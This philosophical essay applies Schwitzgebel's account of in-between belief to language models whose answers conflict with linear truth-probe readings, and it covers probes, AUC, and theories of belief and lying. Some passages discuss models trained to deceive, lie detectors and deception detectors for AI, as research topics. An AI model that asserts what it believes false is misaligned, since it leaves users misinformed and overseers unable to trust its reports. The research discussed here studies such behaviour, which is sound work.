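# In-between belief as a verdict on language models whose answers conflict with their internal states

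## When a model's answer and its internal state disagree

A subject has an in-between belief when it is not quite right to say either that she believes something or that she does not. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends this verdict in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010) for people whose actions do not match what they sincerely say, such as a man who knows that a bridge on his commute has closed but keeps driving to it.

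Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can show a split that looks similar. Researchers can compare a model's answer with the numbers inside the model as it processes the question, and sometimes the two conflict. Role-play is an easy case to explain because the model is acting a part. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) notes that a model that can tell you that the Earth orbits the Sun will deny it when playing Aristotle. When the researchers told models to play historical figures, the answers changed a great deal but the internal signs of what is true changed little. The harder case is a model that plays no part and answers a simple question directly, but still has an internal state that conflicts with its answer.

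### Activations and probes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the words "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again. To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, the vector for a token picks up information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector of the last token in the text.

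These vectors are the model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, distinguish them from the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are temporary and belong to a single computation. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token at each of its 32 layers.

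The numbers are unlabeled, so a researcher who wants to know what they encode usually trains a second, much smaller program called a probe. Goldstein and Levinstein use an example from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model only on lists of moves, with no description of the board or the rules, and then trained probes to guess from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

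A truth probe works the same way, but it is trained on statements that people have already labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, generated most of theirs from templates, with sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", because they wanted statements simple enough that the model would almost certainly understand them. The researcher feeds each statement to the model and records the activation at one layer, normally at the last token. The position matters because information in these models flows only forward. As Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the vector for "The" in "The earth is round" contains nothing about the words after it, while the vector for "round" can draw on the whole sentence. Training uses only these vectors and their labels, and adjusts the probe until its output is as close as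 possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true statements and 800 false ones.

The first and longest stage of training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model might still represent truth internally. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is processing will predict the next words better. The paper's one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false.

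### An invented example

Most truth probes are linear, which means that they do nothing cleverer than a weighted sum. The probe multiplies each number in the activation (h) by a weight of its own (w), adds up the products, and adds one more number called the bias (b). A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the total, z, into the range from 0 to 1:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probe reading = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

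A total of zero gives a reading of 0.5, a positive total gives a higher reading, and a negative total gives a lower one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) omit the bias and instead subtract the average activation first, which has much the same effect. They call the list of weights the "truth direction".

This example and its numbers are invented, and the activation has four entries instead of the thousands a real one would have. A model asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia answers "yes". A researcher then runs the statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" through the same model, records the activation at the last token and applies a truth probe with a bias of 0.3.

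| Entry | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The products add up to −1.9, and the bias brings the total to −1.6. The sigmoid turns −1.6 into 0.17, so the probe gives the statement a 17% chance of being true. With a threshold of one half, this counts as "no", but the model's stated answer is "yes". A divided model is one whose answer conflicts with its probe reading or with its other behaviour.

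If the bias were 2.5 instead of 0.3, the total would be 0.6 and the reading 0.65. The disagreement would be gone, even though the activation would be the same.

### Ranking true above false

Because a probe's results can depend heavily on the cutoff between accepting and rejecting a statement, researchers often grade a probe by how well it ranks statements. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC). The curve plots the share of true statements that the probe accepts against the share of false statements that it accepts, as the cutoff moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and an exactly backwards ranking has an AUC of 0.

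Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, and three false ones scores of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible true-false pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But every score is below 0.5, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the probe classifies all six statements as false and gets half of them right, which is no better than guessing.

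A badly placed cutoff between YES and NO can also make a model look as if it is concealing knowledge. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a small model that answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, half of them wrongly. A probe on its activations nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Most of that information was also present in the model's scores for YES and NO, but the YES score was higher every time.

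A probe with a good AUC on one set of statements may also do badly on another. When Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier truth probe, it classified about 82% of scientific statements correctly. On similar statements containing "not" ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), its accuracy was between 37% and 41%, worse than chance. The probe had evidently learned a feature that correlates with truth in plain affirmative sentences. Poulis and colleagues found that performance on negated sentences depends on the layer. Probes that they trained on affirmative sentences about cities had an AUC near 0 on the negated versions in some early layers, but recovered in the middle layers. They also found that probes worked best when judging a statement meant recalling a fact, and broke down when the model had to count or calculate.

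Truth probes seem to pick up more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) includes a control, a classifier given only the words of each statement, without the activations. After training on comparisons of numbers, this classifier got 49% right on statements about Spanish vocabulary, while Marks and Tegmark's probes on two sizes of model both got 97%. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, they got 7% right on the smaller model and 55% on the larger. My invented Sydney statement is about the easiest case for a probe, a short affirmative sentence about a well-known fact. A reading of 0.17 on a disputed claim in economics would deserve much less trust.

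### From a probe reading to a belief

Even when a probe's probabilities are reliable, the model may not hold those probabilities as its own degrees of belief. Training penalised only the probe for assigning bad probabilities to statements. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices well by predicting the opposite of what an uncle, who is always wrong, says. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his opinions, and he goes on buying shares according to his own. Likewise, a probe might extract the truth about Sydney from activations that the model uses for something else.

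There is some evidence against this worry, at least for simple statements. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced some of its activations with ones recorded from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacing the activations at the end of the statement was enough to push the model towards TRUE. So the model's verdict does depend on activations in the place where probes can tell true statements from false ones. The experiment doesn't settle whether that dependence amounts to belief.

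Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe belief in *Belief* as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Philosophers disagree about what having that attitude requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out the main positions. On a dispositional theory, to believe p is to be disposed to act as though p were true, and on most recent versions also to think and feel that way. On a representational theory, to believe p is to have an inner representation of p that plays the right role, for example by being available for reasoning and planning. On an interpretationist theory, to believe p is to behave in a way that an observer can best predict and make sense of by attributing that belief.

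Each theory makes different evidence relevant in the Sydney case. A dispositionalist will want to know what else the model would do, such as whether it would book a hotel in Sydney or Canberra if asked to plan a visit to the Australian parliament. A representationalist will care more about the activation and how the rest of the model uses it. An interpretationist will try both attributions and see which predicts more of the model's output. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a similar test and found that, for the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief was enough to predict responses to many differently worded prompts. That is a reason to expect strong models to be fairly coherent overall, but it doesn't settle how to describe a case where the evidence conflicts.

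There may also be no right answer. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the two best-known interpretationists, both held that incompatible interpretations of a person can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which belief she really has. Goldstein and Levinstein raise, but leave open, the more drastic possibility that language models are so unlike the minds we know that there is no fact about whether our ordinary concepts apply to them.

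### Why the belief matters for lying

To lie, on the common definition, is to assert what one believes to be false. The traditional philosophical definition adds that the speaker must intend the listener to believe the assertion, though philosophers dispute this condition. The speaker's own belief is what matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but by chance the comrade is there, and the guards find him. The prisoner still lied, whereas someone who repeats a falsehood they believe has only made a mistake.

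So the falsity of "Sydney is the capital of Australia" doesn't settle whether the model lied when it answered "yes". In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) give the example of a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might have learned to produce the sentence by reflex, without a belief either way. The three researchers test lie detectors, which requires genuine lies. When they surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most of those models held the beliefs that would make their statements lies.

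One common remedy is belief elicitation, which means asking the same question in neutral ways to find out what the model believes before testing whether it lies. Cooney and colleagues did this in part of their work, keeping only the trivia questions that a model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt pushed it to lie. In the Sydney case, the question was already neutral and the model said "yes", so by this test it believes that Sydney is the capital and made an honest mistake. Anyone who takes the probe reading as the belief will conclude that the model believes Sydney is not the capital, and that it lied. Both verdicts assume a settled belief, meaning that it is plainly correct to say either that the model believes the statement or that it believes the opposite.

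That assumption may be wrong, because a divided model may be in between believing and not believing what it asserts, as Schwitzgebel thinks some people are. If it is, what can we say about whether it answered honestly?

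## The in-between view of divided people

Schwitzgebel developed his view for people, mainly in three papers from 2001, 2002 and 2010. It rests on a theory of what belief is. If the theory is right, some people have no settled belief about something they sincerely assert, and learning more about them would not change that.

### Stereotypes and dispositions

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions. Salt is soluble even while it sits dry in a jar, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Character traits are clusters of dispositions. A hot-tempered person tends to react angrily to small provocations, get frustrated quickly and cool off slowly after a fight. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000, in print 2002) calls the cluster that people ordinarily associate with a trait its dispositional stereotype. He thinks that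 to be hot-tempered is just to match the stereotype, and that believing something works in much the same way.

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. She is also disposed to have certain experiences, such as surprise if she opens the fridge and finds no beer, and has cognitive dispositions, such as to infer that there is beer in the house. Older dispositional theories concentrated on behaviour and hoped to explain experience away. Schwitzgebel makes experience central, so if a language model has no experiences, it is hard for it to have all the dispositions that go with a belief.

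On this account, to believe p is to have a dispositional profile that matches the stereotype for p closely enough and in the right respects. The profile consists of all the subject's dispositions to say, do, infer and feel things that bear on p. How close the match has to be depends on why we are asking. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even silent agreement isn't enough, because a person can inwardly agree with a sentence she doesn't really understand.

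Nobody could write out a whole stereotype, but the account doesn't require it. Schwitzgebel points out that people would know roughly what to expect of someone who believed that Ed's bowling ball was stuffed with custard, even if they had never thought of the idea. They will differ over details, much as they differ over what a typical chair looks like, but they agree on the central cases. *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2013) later extended the account from belief to attitudes in general.

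### Excusing conditions

The dispositions in a stereotype hold only other things being equal. Joe knows there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy, so he offers his guest nothing and even denies having any. His denial is no reason to doubt that he believes the beer is there. Nor would his silence be, if speaking would set off a bomb. Joe will agree that there is beer in the fridge if he hears the question, understands the language, is able to reply and has not decided to lie. Schwitzgebel uses the term "excusing conditions" for circumstances in which failing to show a disposition does not count against having the belief. Other sound generalisations have similar exceptions. For example, traffic in Los Angeles slows at around five on weekdays, but not on a holiday or in a freak snowstorm.

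A liar's words depart from the stereotype for what he believes, but his intention to lie explains and so excuses the departure, which leaves his belief as settled as before. Rowbottom (2007) raised a similar case against Schwitzgebel's first paper in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*. He imagines a skater who moves warily over thin ice but warns nobody, because he would love to see someone fall through. Rowbottom thinks the skater has a real belief underneath his mixed dispositions. Schwitzgebel can agree that the skater plainly believes the ice is thin, since his malice excuses the missing warnings.

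Other mismatches can't be explained by lying, misunderstanding or pressure from other people. If Joe says he has no beer in a case like this, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realise the beer is there. Some unclear cases fall between these two kinds. Joe might know that his fridge is full of Budweiser but not think that Budweiser is a kind of beer.

Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could sort all the excused mismatches from the rest, but he describes what people consider when they decide. They consider how far the mismatch spreads. Joe's lie affects little beyond what he tells his guest; once the guest leaves, he will think and act like someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. They also consider how much the affected situations matter. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* adds a rough test: we should reject a proposed excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation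 useless. Someone might insist that Joe believes there is beer in the fridge, although Joe never says so, never looks there for beer and is never surprised to find none, and offer a separate excuse for each failure. If we accepted all these excuses, we could predict nothing about what Joe will do or think from the claim that he has this belief.

Under the test, not every odd reaction is a lapse of belief. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that the floor will hold him, because his reaction is confined to one setting and he would draw all the usual conclusions about how solid the floor is.

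### Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben

The 2010 paper describes three people whose mismatches are much wider.

Juliet is a white American philosophy professor. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling and has defended it many times, sincerely and rather heatedly. But on the first day of class, the Black students never look bright to her. When one of them makes an insightful comment, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it, and her bias affects her grading. When she helps to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence of intelligence from a Black applicant than from a white one. Juliet may know all this about herself. Sometimes she tries to correct for it by reading Black students' comments especially generously, but nobody can keep up that effort all the time.

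Kaipeng has become a Stoic and sincerely judges that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and accepts them. But he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he fears pain. When a good person dies, he is sorry, and not only for the friends left behind. He also does more to avoid his own death than duty requires.

Ben drives to work over a bridge. He reads an email saying that it will be shut for a month and realises at once that he needs another route. The next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email when he sees the bridge. The day after, he does the same. He forgets to leave early, and he talks his spouse into fetching the dry cleaning without noticing that his new route passes the cleaner's.

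Schwitzgebel considers two objections about Ben. The first is that, at the moment he reads the email, Ben surely believes outright that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel can allow this, since Ben's dispositions may all fit that belief for a moment and later become mixed again. The second is that Ben seems to *know* all along that the bridge is closed, and most epistemologists think that knowing something requires believing it. Schwitzgebel would rather give up that principle. He suggests that knowing is having a capacity, while believing is having a tendency, and that Ben has the capacity to be right about the bridge even when he doesn't tend to use it.

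### From partial matches to vagueness

The general argument for in-between cases runs as follows.

1. Believing p involves many dispositions, or one very broad one.
2. A person can have some of these dispositions, or some of the breadth, and lack the rest.
3. Excuses can account for some of the gaps, but there are limits to what we can excuse.
4. So some people have only part of the pattern, and there is a continuum of cases between having all of it and having none.
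5. No sharp line divides the continuum into believers and non-believers.
6. So "believes p" is a vague expression, and it has borderline cases.

The argument relies heavily on its third step. To reject it, a defender of sharp lines could say that anyone who has enough of the pattern to be a candidate for the belief has all of it, and that some excuse always accounts for what seems to be missing. That would have to be a law of nature without exceptions, and it is hard to see why people would obey it. The fifth step is less secure, and Schwitzgebel calls it plausible without trying to prove it.

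He also suggests that readers who insist every statement is either true or false can reserve "believes" for the clear cases. It is then false that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent and false that she believes they are not, but true that she "in-between believes" each. This doesn't get rid of the vagueness, because some people will fall between fully believing something and only in-between believing it.

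Schwitzgebel compares belief to the stability of his computer, which almost never crashes except when he has recently run a print job. If his son wants to play games on it during a flight, he can say that it is stable, but he had better not say so to a friend who wants to print her dissertation chapters. The most careful answer describes when the computer crashes and when it doesn't, and nobody will think that this description leaves out a further fact about whether the machine is really stable. He holds that the same is true of people. Once we know everything that Juliet is disposed to do, think and feel, there is nothing more to find out about what she believes.

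The argument establishes that there are borderline cases, but it doesn't show that Juliet is one of them. Some philosophers say that she believes what she professes. Others say that she believes the opposite, that she believes both, or that she shifts between the two (Rowbottom suggests a degree of belief that changes with the context). The in-between verdict is justified only if it describes her better than these views do. The main reason to think it does is that her dispositions are evenly divided. She argues like an egalitarian and is shocked when someone says something openly racist, but her expectations of her students and of job applicants are not those of an egalitarian. Her racist reactions are too many and too varied to excuse, and they include judgments about particular people as well as feelings.

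### Why one probability is often not enough

Low confidence weakens a person's match with a stereotype. If Joe is only fairly sure he has beer, he will say "let me check" instead of offering his guest one, and he will be less surprised to find none. A number such as 0.6 may be a good summary of his state. A divided person may seem to be in the same state, with just a middling degree of confidence.

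An intermediate degree of confidence poorly describes Geraldine, an example from the 2002 paper. Her teenage son smokes marijuana. At lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely says that her own son has no such problem. When he comes home late at night with bloodshot eyes, she is frightened and doesn't believe his denials. In one mood she would tell her therapist that he smokes, and in another she would take it back and mean it. She is never 60% confident that he smokes. She is sure of one thing at lunch and of nearly the opposite late at night, so an average of the two wouldn't describe her at either time.

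Ellen, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, learned Spanish in high school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she would give up the rule if she thought of that word. No single level of confidence in the rule predicts both what she says about grammar and how she speaks.

A person's match with a stereotype can therefore vary in more than one way. Geraldine's depends on her mood and her company, while Ellen's depends on whether a counterexample occurs to her. Forgetting can also change the match, as when Schwitzgebel describes losing the phone number of an old apartment in Berkeley. At first he could recite it easily, later it took some effort, and later still he needed a prompt. By then, he might be certain of the number with one prompt and have no idea with another. Giving all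 these people a score of 0.6 would hide these differences. A probe reading is also a single number, so it cannot distinguish a subject who is unsure from one who is confidently divided.

### What the label names

Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, warns against picturing in-between belief as a third state between belief and disbelief. The label is a convenient way to say that a person doesn't fully fit any of the nearby stereotypes, whether for believing p, believing not-p or merely imagining p.

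Tumulty's main examples are people with delusions. Someone with the Capgras delusion may say that an impostor has replaced her husband, yet not report him missing and calmly share a bed with the supposed impostor. Tumulty thinks that if she doesn't really believe it, she needn't have some other definite attitude, such as imagining it. She may just be believing badly, just as someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" isn't necessarily singing a different song. Tumulty adds that a person can also be in between when there is no clear difference between lacking a disposition and having an inhibited one.

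So we learn little from the label "in between" by itself. Juliet and Ben are both in between, but they have almost nothing else in common. Any useful account of either would include which dispositions fit the belief, which do not, and in what circumstances.

In everyday conversation, a plain yes or no is often good enough. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can fairly say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. If one Black student is advising another about whether to take Juliet's class, the student can fairly say that Juliet doesn't believe this. Juliet is the same in both cases, but the most useful short description of her is different. In Tumulty's terms, such statements can be convenient without being flatly true, and they mislead only if the listener goes on to expect dispositions that the person lacks.

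### The practical argument

Schwitzgebel's case for counting everyday conduct as part of belief is practical, because he thinks there are only more and less useful ways of using the word. In his view, asking what belief really is makes no more sense than asking whether the ace is really the highest card, whatever game people are playing.

The in-between view starts from the fact that a person can be completely persuaded of something and still think and react in the old way. Often people adjust quickly. If someone tells Schwitzgebel that John has replaced Georgia as department chair, he will at once start putting his forms in John's box and taking his questions to John's office, though he may still catch himself on the way to find Georgia. Judgments about what matters in life take hold much more slowly. Schwitzgebel sincerely says that his family is more important than his work, but he leaves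 home early and comes back late, thinks about philosophy on family vacations, and takes more pleasure in his growing prestige than in his son's success at school. He says he "kind of" believes that his family is more important.

Schwitzgebel thinks that "belief" should cover how we treat people and what we expect of them, as well as what we sincerely conclude when we think a question over. Using the word this way draws attention to gaps between judgment and conduct. If it covered only sincere conclusions, a person like Juliet could examine her opinions about race, find them all in order and feel that she had nothing left to fix. Schwitzgebel finds that picture of ourselves far too comfortable. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) makes the same case using respect for the working poor. Someone may agree that they deserve as much respect as the well paid, but to really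 believe it she has to act accordingly.

This is a good practical argument against saying that Juliet simply believes what she professes. It is much weaker against saying that she believes the races are unequal, because that verdict draws at least as much attention to the gap between her words and her behavior. If Schwitzgebel had to choose, he would attribute the racist belief to her, since it better captures how she behaves from day to day. He objects that this verdict leaves out her considered view of the evidence and the side she takes in an argument, which also influence what she does. A critic could also mark the gap by keeping the word "belief" for sincere judgment and using a second word for the habits that go against it, so the practical argument can't decide the matter alone.

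### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

Most philosophers had given up dispositional theories of belief before Schwitzgebel revived them. The main reason was that a person's actions depend on her other attitudes as well as on the belief in question. Socrates, for example, believed there was hemlock in the cup and drank it. Moore and Botterill (2023) argue in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that appealing to stereotypes doesn't solve this problem.

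Moore and Botterill complain that dispositionalists choose examples in which nearly everyone wants the same thing. People who believe that it is raining take umbrellas because most people like to stay dry. But someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might go back to bed or run for a train, and someone on a battlefield might do something else. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular connection with what people want. All that seems to remain is a tendency to say so when asked, and even that requires a wish to be informative. Moore and Botterill conclude that the vast majority of beliefs have no stereotype, and that any apparent stereotype reflects common preferences. For example, a person who believes that there is beer in the fridge may throw it out if they think that alcohol contaminates a home.

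They also reject the analogy with character. Greed shows itself in recognisable ways, but a belief inclines us to nothing in particular until it combines with other attitudes. It is stored information, which we can put to any use. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long the trip takes with each means of transport, with a special exception for limping.

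The best reply is that other attitudes were part of the account from the start. The believer in the 2002 paper is disposed to go to the fridge *if she wants a beer*. Tumulty similarly notes that two people who both believe p can behave differently in the same circumstances because their other attitudes differ. Moore and Botterill expect this reply, and object that a full list of such conditions for the belief that it is 6.30 would be "horridly disjunctive". It would be, but Schwitzgebel never relied on a list. People who are told that Anna thinks it is 6.30 and that her train leaves at seven can say what she is likely to do without having memorised a list of conditions.

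Schwitzgebel's definition can mention desires because he only wants to say when it is right to attribute a particular belief to a person, and for that he can take the rest of her mind for granted. The definition would be circular if he were trying to explain all mental states in non-mental terms.

The stereotype for the Napoleon belief also includes inferences and feelings, so it is not as thin as the objection implies. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena, and knows that St Helena is an island, is disposed to conclude that he died on an island. She would be puzzled by a guidebook that placed his death in Paris. Neither reaction depends on an unusual desire. Moore and Botterill accept that beliefs produce such reactions but deny that believing consists in having them.

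The two sides disagree about whether stored information would still be a belief if it had none of these effects. In a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel allows that stored representations might give people their dispositional profiles. He denies that being stored is what makes something a belief. He also thinks representationalists have trouble specifying what is stored. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he asks which of the vast number of nearly redundant ways of representing a single fact a person is supposed to have stored.

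A more radical reply drops the idea that each belief has its own stereotype. Owens (2014), a dispositionalist, argues in a doctoral thesis that talk of beliefs and desires describes a person's whole dispositional profile at once. On this view, no single belief needs typical effects of its own, so the objection no longer applies. But the view also makes it harder to say which belief a divided person only partly has.

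The objection does rule out a crude version of the theory, on which each belief comes with a fixed set of behaviours whatever else the person thinks or wants. It weakens the verdict on Ben much less. Moore and Botterill offer their own explanation of his case, in which he has the new information about the bridge in his mind, but when he is tired early in the morning, an old belief or a habit controls his driving instead. They add that finding a representation in someone's mind doesn't settle what the person as a whole believes, and that some cases may have no clear-cut answer. Schwitzgebel and Tumulty both point out that in-between cases can arise on any theory that sets several conditions for belief, because a subject may meet only some of them. If the condition is to have an inner representation that plays the role of a belief, a representation may play only part of that role.

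## Other verdicts on divided people, applied to models

Most philosophers who write about people like Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but doesn't grade or hire like an egalitarian, reject the in-between verdict. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel answers the main defenders of four rival verdicts. Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, points out that these defenders all assume Juliet definitely believes one thing or another. They attribute any conduct this leaves unexplained to another definite state, such as a fear, a habit or a second belief.

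None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so anyone who wants a verdict on a model has to extend their views. A fifth view is also possible for models, though it hardly arises for Juliet. It holds that the network and the character it plays are two different believers.

### Believing what one says on reflection

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that belief governs our thoughtful, reasoned responses. Gendler mainly argues that beliefs aim at the truth and so change when the evidence changes. Juliet formed her opinion about race and intelligence by studying the research, and she would presumably revise it if the research had come out differently. Her low expectations of Black students stay the same whatever she reads. Gendler calls such states "aliefs", automatic associations that can produce behaviour without being beliefs. Juliet believes in equality and has a racist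 alief, so she doesn't contradict herself.

Zimmerman argues from how we treat people who have false beliefs. A man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to the place where the bin used to be. It would be silly to call him ignorant, or to argue with him about where the bin is now. Since those are normal responses to a false belief, Zimmerman concludes that the man doesn't have one.

Schwitzgebel answers that only some of our normal responses to divided people are inappropriate. Ben, who keeps driving towards the closed bridge, can fairly call himself stupid for thinking it was open, and a friend can remind him of the email. We can praise Juliet for how well she weighed the evidence, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

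Schwitzgebel argues, against Gendler, that habits often follow the evidence. After he starts parking in a new lot, he soon heads in a new direction when he leaves his office. Someone who learns that "LOL" means "laughing out loud", not "lots of love", will react differently to the next message that contains it. Considered opinions, meanwhile, can resist evidence. Schwitzgebel imagines that Juliet's opinion is tied to her politics, and he suspects that many liberals would be very slow to give it up if they met contrary evidence.

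Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, asks how sensitive to evidence a state must be to count as a belief. It might have to respond to all evidence, respond systematically, respond at once, or just respond to some evidence. What people say often fails the three stronger requirements. A baseball fielder who watches the ball leave the bat can run to the right spot but can't say where the ball will land. A meat eater dismisses every report of cruelty in slaughterhouses, but would say something different if he visited one. A student of set theory reads a conclusive proof several times before he accepts that some infinities are larger than others. What people say does meet the weakest requirement, but so do many habits. Reflection doesn't always help either. Marley-Payne cites a 1999 experiment in which basketball experts predicted a game less accurately if they had to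 analyse their reasons first.

A defender of Gendler could reply that, in the cases that matter, stated opinions respond to what people are told and automatic reactions don't. If the staff tell a nervous visitor that a glass walkway is safe, she changes her answer to "is it safe?" but keeps trembling. Marley-Payne accepts that this difference holds in the standard examples. It is a good reason to say that the visitor believes she is safe, and Schwitzgebel agrees that she does. It is less convincing for Juliet, because some of her racist responses are themselves judgments. She concludes that one applicant is less able than another, and she could give reasons. A rule that belief follows considered judgment doesn't decide between her general judgment that the races are equally intelligent and her judgments about particular people.

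This view implies that the model that answered "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia believes what it stated, and that the low probe reading reflects something like an alief. But Gendler's argument doesn't apply well to models, because a model's internal states don't lag behind its answers as Juliet's habits lag behind her opinions. The model computes its activations afresh from the text it receives, so the activations and the answer can change as soon as someone adds a sentence to the prompt.

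It is also unclear which of a model's outputs express a considered judgment. Many chatbots write out some reasoning before they reply, and the reasoning can conflict with the reply. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, describe asking Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but told the user it was incorrect, then took that back in the next sentence and apologised. The researchers attribute the error to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. If belief follows considered judgment, the model believed all along that 3 + 5 = 8, and its first answer did not express that belief. A one-word "yes" about Sydney may be no more considered than that "No". Anyone who holds this view should let the model reason about the question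 before deciding what it believes.

### Believing what one's conduct shows

David Hunter takes the opposite side, at least for some cases. He holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Juliet marks essays, chooses staff and chats to cashiers in ways that would make sense if Black people were less intelligent, so on Hunter's view she believes that they are. She also rejects this belief, and Hunter calls such beliefs "alienated". He compares her to a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. Her disapproval doesn't show that she lacks the racist belief, just as the smoker's wish doesn't show that he lacks the desire to smoke.

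This view fits our usual reasons for asking what someone believes. Juliet's students and colleagues want to know how she will treat them, and she spends far more of her life dealing with people than debating equality.

Schwitzgebel has three objections. The first is that nobody talks this way. Juliet would never say "I believe that Black people are less intelligent, but I judge that belief to be false". The second is that Hunter leaves out Juliet's considered view. The third is that the view conflicts with Hunter's own definition. One of Juliet's goals is presumably to accept truths and reject falsehoods, so when she rejects the racist claim as false, she is not acting as she would need to act if it were true. Schwitzgebel concludes that an alienated belief is always only partly held.

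The first objection has a good answer. Juliet's imagined sentence resembles "It's raining but I don't believe that it is", which philosophers call a Moorean sentence after G. E. Moore. It sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Borgoni (2015), in *Dissonance and Moorean Propositions*, argues that some divided people are justified in asserting such sentences, because they hold a considered view and also recognise that they have a belief that opposes it. Borgoni still thinks it is irrational to be divided in this way.

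The third objection proves less than Schwitzgebel claims. On his own account, no single disposition is necessary for a belief. Someone who repudiated a belief once a year, and lived by it the rest of the time, could match the stereotype closely enough to count as having it. So Hunter can still hold that some alienated beliefs are full beliefs. Juliet is a harder case, since she often defends equality, reacts with shock to open racism and sometimes tries to correct her own grading. Hunter allows that the in-between verdict may sometimes be right.

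Applied to models, Hunter's view emphasizes what a model does when nobody is asking for its opinion. Suppose the Sydney model is asked to book a hotel in Australia's capital and books one in Canberra. On Hunter's view, this is strong evidence that it doesn't believe what it said. The probe reading carries less weight because it isn't conduct. Unless an internal representation counts in its own right, the reading matters only as a clue to what the model is likely to do.

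Many models do little besides converse, so we have little conduct to judge them by. Juliet's students, by contrast, discount what she says because they can see what she does in class. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a system that only converses has no strong distinction between acting and speaking. We can easily catch it saying one thing and later the opposite, but nothing shows which of the two it believes. Agents that book travel, write software or spend money give better evidence, and Smith and colleagues suggest studying them for this reason.

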